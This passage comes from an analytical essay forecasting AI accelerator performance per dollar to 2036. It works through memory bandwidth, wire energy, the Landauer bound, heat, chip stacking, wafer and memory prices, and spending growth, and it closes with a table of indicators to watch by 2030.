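The larger package also has less memory bandwidth for each compute die, because it has two stacks per die instead of Rubin's four. Each stack would have to be twice as fast to match Rubin's bandwidth per die, and faster still to keep up with faster dies. According to the site that published 李, Samsung confirmed in July that its HBM5 will use a 2 nm process and run more than 50% faster than the previous generation, HBM4E. With 24 stacks at Rubin's 2.4 terabytes per second each, a package would have about 58 terabytes per second, or three times Rubin's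 bandwidth. If each stack were 50% faster, the total would be about 86 terabytes per second.

Not all of these plans are on schedule. In April 2025 TSMC planned to start volume production of SoW-X, a wafer-sized package, in 2027. A year later it expected a 40-reticle version in 2029, which looks like a two-year delay.

### Which physical limits matter by 2036?

#### Moving data along wires

Transistors have become much more efficient, but wires have not. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of very roughly 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and shrinking it hardly changes this, because its neighbours move closer as it gets thinner. At 0.7 volts, charging one millimetre of wire takes

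0.2 × 0.7² ≈ 0.1 picojoules

For random data, a wire has to be charged for about a quarter of the bits. Sending a 16-bit number 10 millimetres across a chip therefore takes

16 × 10 × 0.1 × 1/4 ≈ 4 picojoules

Nvidia's B300 uses about 0.5 picojoules per 16-bit operation, counting all of its power, so sending one number across part of the chip takes as much energy as eight operations. Voltage falls very little from one node to the next, so the energy needed to move data one millimetre stays nearly constant. Designers can use less energy on data movement by shortening the distance or by using each number more often once it arrives. The energy needed to move data is the limit most likely to hold back efficiency before 2036.

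#### The Landauer bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The B300 uses 0.5 picojoules per operation, enough to erase about 170 million bits at this limit.

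That comparison makes the remaining room look larger than it is, because one operation involves many transistors and each must switch reliably. Suppose 336 billion transistors, as many as in Rubin, switch two billion times a second. To keep random heat from causing more than about one error a day, each switch needs roughly 85 times the Landauer energy. If a 16-bit operation takes a thousand switches, the floor is

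1,000 × 85 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules

This is about 2,000 times less than the B300 uses. Even with efficiency growing by 40% a year, a chip would need more than 20 years to get there, so the Landauer bound is a poor reason to expect a slowdown by 2036. The calculation also leaves out wires, which will stop progress long before chips become that efficient.

#### Heat

The GPU in the GB300 has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon and draws up to 1,400 watts, including the power for its memory. That is nearly 0.9 watts per square millimetre, about ten times the power density of a kitchen hotplate.

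New nodes do not necessarily increase heat per unit of area. With 1.2 times the density and 27.5% less power per circuit, a chip running at the same speed gives off 13% less heat per unit of area. If the designer uses the improvement to raise speed instead, each circuit draws as much power as before, and heat per unit of area rises by 20%. Heat therefore limits how much of the extra speed designers can use. It is a more serious obstacle to stacking, because two layers of logic must release their heat through the same surface.

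#### Number formats

Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, which could increase raw operations by about a factor of four if models still worked. Growth from this source must therefore end before long, which limits any projection based on raw operations at the lowest precision. The bit-weighted rates of 37% and 49% are safer in this respect.

#### Memory bandwidth

The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips has grown 3.7-fold every five years, or 14-fold in ten years, while their 16-bit speed grew 14-fold in five. Rubin can perform about 210 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If both trends continued, a chip in 2036 could perform about 3,000, and a program that performs 200 operations on each byte would use about 7% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

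For such a program, the actual gain over ten years would be 14-fold, however fast arithmetic became. Nvidia has little reason to build such an unbalanced chip, and Rubin already moved the ratio in the other direction. More likely, arithmetic speed will grow more slowly than before, because designers will devote more of the silicon, power and money to memory.

### Ways around the memory and wiring limits

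HBM stacks finished memory dies, so a stack of 16 needs 16 processed dies. This saves space and shortens the wires but does little to lower the cost per bit. In 3D DRAM, a factory would build many layers of cells on one wafer and etch through them together, as factories already do for flash. One approach is to lay each tall capacitor on its side. DRAM is harder to build this way than flash because every cell needs both a capacitor and a transistor that leaks almost no charge. Success would matter a great deal, since DRAM density now grows slowly. But new kinds of memory have a poor record, and a forecast for 2036 shouldn't depend on this one.

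Stacked logic is closer. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as for stacked N2 dies. IT之家 gives the spacing of the connections as 4.5 micrometres, which allows

(1,000 / 4.5)² ≈ 49,000

connections per square millimetre. A signal can then travel a few tens of micrometres upwards instead of several millimetres sideways, so stacking directly reduces the energy spent on wires. It doesn't reduce the amount of silicon. TSMC now expects capacity for stacking 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from a plan of 20,000 for the end of 2026, according to 快科技. That suggests that customers really do intend to use it.

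Optical links help over longer distances. Today, a signal usually crosses the circuit board as electricity before a plug-in module converts it into light. Putting the converter inside the chip's package removes most of that electrical path. TSMC claims this doubles power efficiency and cuts the delay to a tenth, with production starting in 2026. The saving applies only to the link, so if links used 10% of a system's energy, halving that would save 5% of the total.

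### Supply and prices

Better chips don't help buyers much if prices rise just as fast. Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that TSMC doesn't expect to meet demand for AI chips for years, and that neither Samsung nor Intel has built enough capacity to fill the gap. Günsch cites journalist Tim Culpan's claim in *Ab 7 nm abwärts* that TSMC is raising prices for every process at 7 nm and below. According to IT之家, wafer prices may rise by up to 20% next year.

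A 20% rise in wafer prices would cancel A14's density gain, so a transistor would cost the same as before. Much of the increase is probably profit rather than engineering cost, since TSMC kept 67.7% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for production. If that share fell to 50%, the same wafers would cost about a third less. Prices could therefore fall once supply catches up.

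Memory prices have risen much faster than wafer prices. The industry forecasts that average revenue per bit will rise about 3.6-fold in 2026. HBM prices can't stay low for long when ordinary DRAM is this expensive, because making one bit of HBM takes as much factory capacity as making three bits of ordinary DRAM.

To see the effect on an accelerator, suppose that ordinary DRAM used to cost $3 per gigabyte and HBM $12 (round numbers for illustration). If the price of ordinary DRAM rises 3.6-fold to $10.80, a memory maker needs at least three times that, or about $32, for a gigabyte of HBM. Otherwise it would earn more by making ordinary DRAM. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes then costs an additional

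288 × (32.40 − 12) ≈ $5,900

If the accelerator sold for $40,000 and Nvidia passed on exactly this cost, the price would rise by 15%, undoing about four months of progress at 49% a year. A company that designs its own chips and used to pay $10,000 for a similar accelerator would pay 59% more, undoing 14 months of progress. The shortage therefore raises the cost of the cheapest source of AI computing by the largest percentage. Long supply contracts can delay the increase, and Nvidia may also accept a lower margin.

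The quarterly series behind the 49% growth rate ended in 2025, before most of the memory shortage, so the data for 2026 could easily show a stall. That would be weak evidence about 2036, because memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms, most recently in 2023. A ten-year forecast should treat the shortage as noise unless it lasts into the 2030s, although a shortage in 2036 itself would still matter.

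### Total computing power is a different quantity

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar grew only 1.49-fold a year. The rest comes from buyers spending more:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68

Spending growth of 68% a year thus accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power, on a logarithmic scale. Spending matters even more for the largest AI models. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train them has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while its cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth on the same scale.

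Mixing up the two quantities leads to large errors in AI forecasts. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, and a forecaster wants to know when smaller organisations will be able to afford it. Using 2.5-fold annual growth, they would predict that the same run will cost about $10 million in five years. At 49% a year it would cost about $136 million, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of 13.

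The opposite mistake, forecasting AI from chip progress alone, is at least as bad, even if the chip forecast is excellent. A forecaster in 2020 who expected training runs to grow only as fast as chips improved, even at 49% a year, would have predicted an 11-fold increase by 2026. The actual increase was about 10,000-fold.

This kind of growth also has different limits, namely money and electricity. Ten more years at 2.5-fold a year would multiply yearly additions by about 9,500. Even if performance per dollar rose 54-fold, spending would have to rise about 177-fold. Starting from $200 billion a year, a round figure well below total sales of logic chips, spending would reach about $35 trillion a year, more than the US economy produces today. If the chips sold in one year now draw 10 gigawatts and efficiency improves by 40% a year, those sold in 2036 would draw about 3,300 gigawatts, roughly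 the average amount the whole world generates now.

Spending growth therefore has to slow well before 2036, unless AI makes the economy grow enormously. But it doesn't have to slow soon. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The largest one known has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. When budgets do stop growing, the computing power added each year will grow only as fast as performance per dollar, and the pace of chip progress will matter much more to AI than it does now.

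### The cases for slower and faster progress

The slower case begins with the nodes. A full step now adds about 20% to density in three years, and new processes take so long to develop that a breakthrough in manufacturing tomorrow would have little effect before the early 2030s. Suppose that everything apart from density produces half as many doublings as it did over the past nine years. Its factor of 7 shrinks to the square root of 7, or about 2.7, and performance per dollar improves by only

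2.7 × 2.2 ≈ 6

in ten years, or about 20% a year. This isn't a far-fetched scenario, given how many of the recent gains came from steps that designers can take only once.

The faster case depends mostly on AI doing the design work. In *TSMC Open Innovation Platform (OIP)*, Rißka describes how AI tools can already cut chip development from 18 months to 12, and may later cut it to nine or even six. They also find many half-percent improvements that engineers used to spend months on or never attempted. Faster chips then help train better AI models, which improve the design tools again.

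How much this would help depends on whether the time saved is a single head start or a lasting increase in speed. If each chip simply reaches the market six months earlier, the gain at 37% a year is a one-off 17%. If designers instead get through ideas 1.5 times as fast for the whole decade, the past factor of 7 becomes

7^1.5 ≈ 19

and multiplying by 2.2 for density gives roughly 40-fold, close to the fastest projection. That is probably too generous for the tools of 2026, because shorter projects don't bring new nodes or new memory any sooner. It may be too cautious for AI systems that can do most of a chip designer's research, which could well exist long before 2036.

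A 16-fold gain is a reasonable middle estimate on this evidence, though the actual gain could exceed it by more than it could fall short. The estimate already accounts for slow nodes, but not for faster design by AI or lower profit margins.

### What to look for by 2030

Price-performance will be a weak test of which growth rate is right. Epoch AI's measure stood at about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar at the end of 2025. By the end of 2030 it would reach 5.6 trillion if it doubled every 2.5 years, or 10.3 trillion if it grew 49% a year. These projections differ by a factor of 1.8, but a trend line's typical error over five years is a factor of about 2.1, so only a result far outside both projections would be very informative.

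Energy efficiency at a fixed 16-bit precision is more informative, because neither profit margins nor shortages affect it. The B300 performs about 2.0 trillion operations per joule. By TSMC's figures, moving the chip from its 5 nm-class process to A12 should raise that to about 7 trillion, even without a better design. If efficiency grew 40% a year from the B300's level, it would reach about 11 trillion by 2030.

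| Observation by 2030 | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per joule, best chips | below 7 trillion | above 11 trillion |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | below 3 trillion | above 20 trillion |
| Density gain promised for the next full node after A14 | below 1.2 times | above 1.3 times |
| Price of a wafer | rises as fast as density | rises much more slowly |
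| Time to design an accelerator | still over a year | six months or less |
| 3D DRAM | still in development | in volume production |

The density figures will be available first. TSMC announced A14 in April 2025, three years before its planned production, so by 2030 it should have published density claims for processes due around 2033, which accelerators sold in 2036 will probably use.
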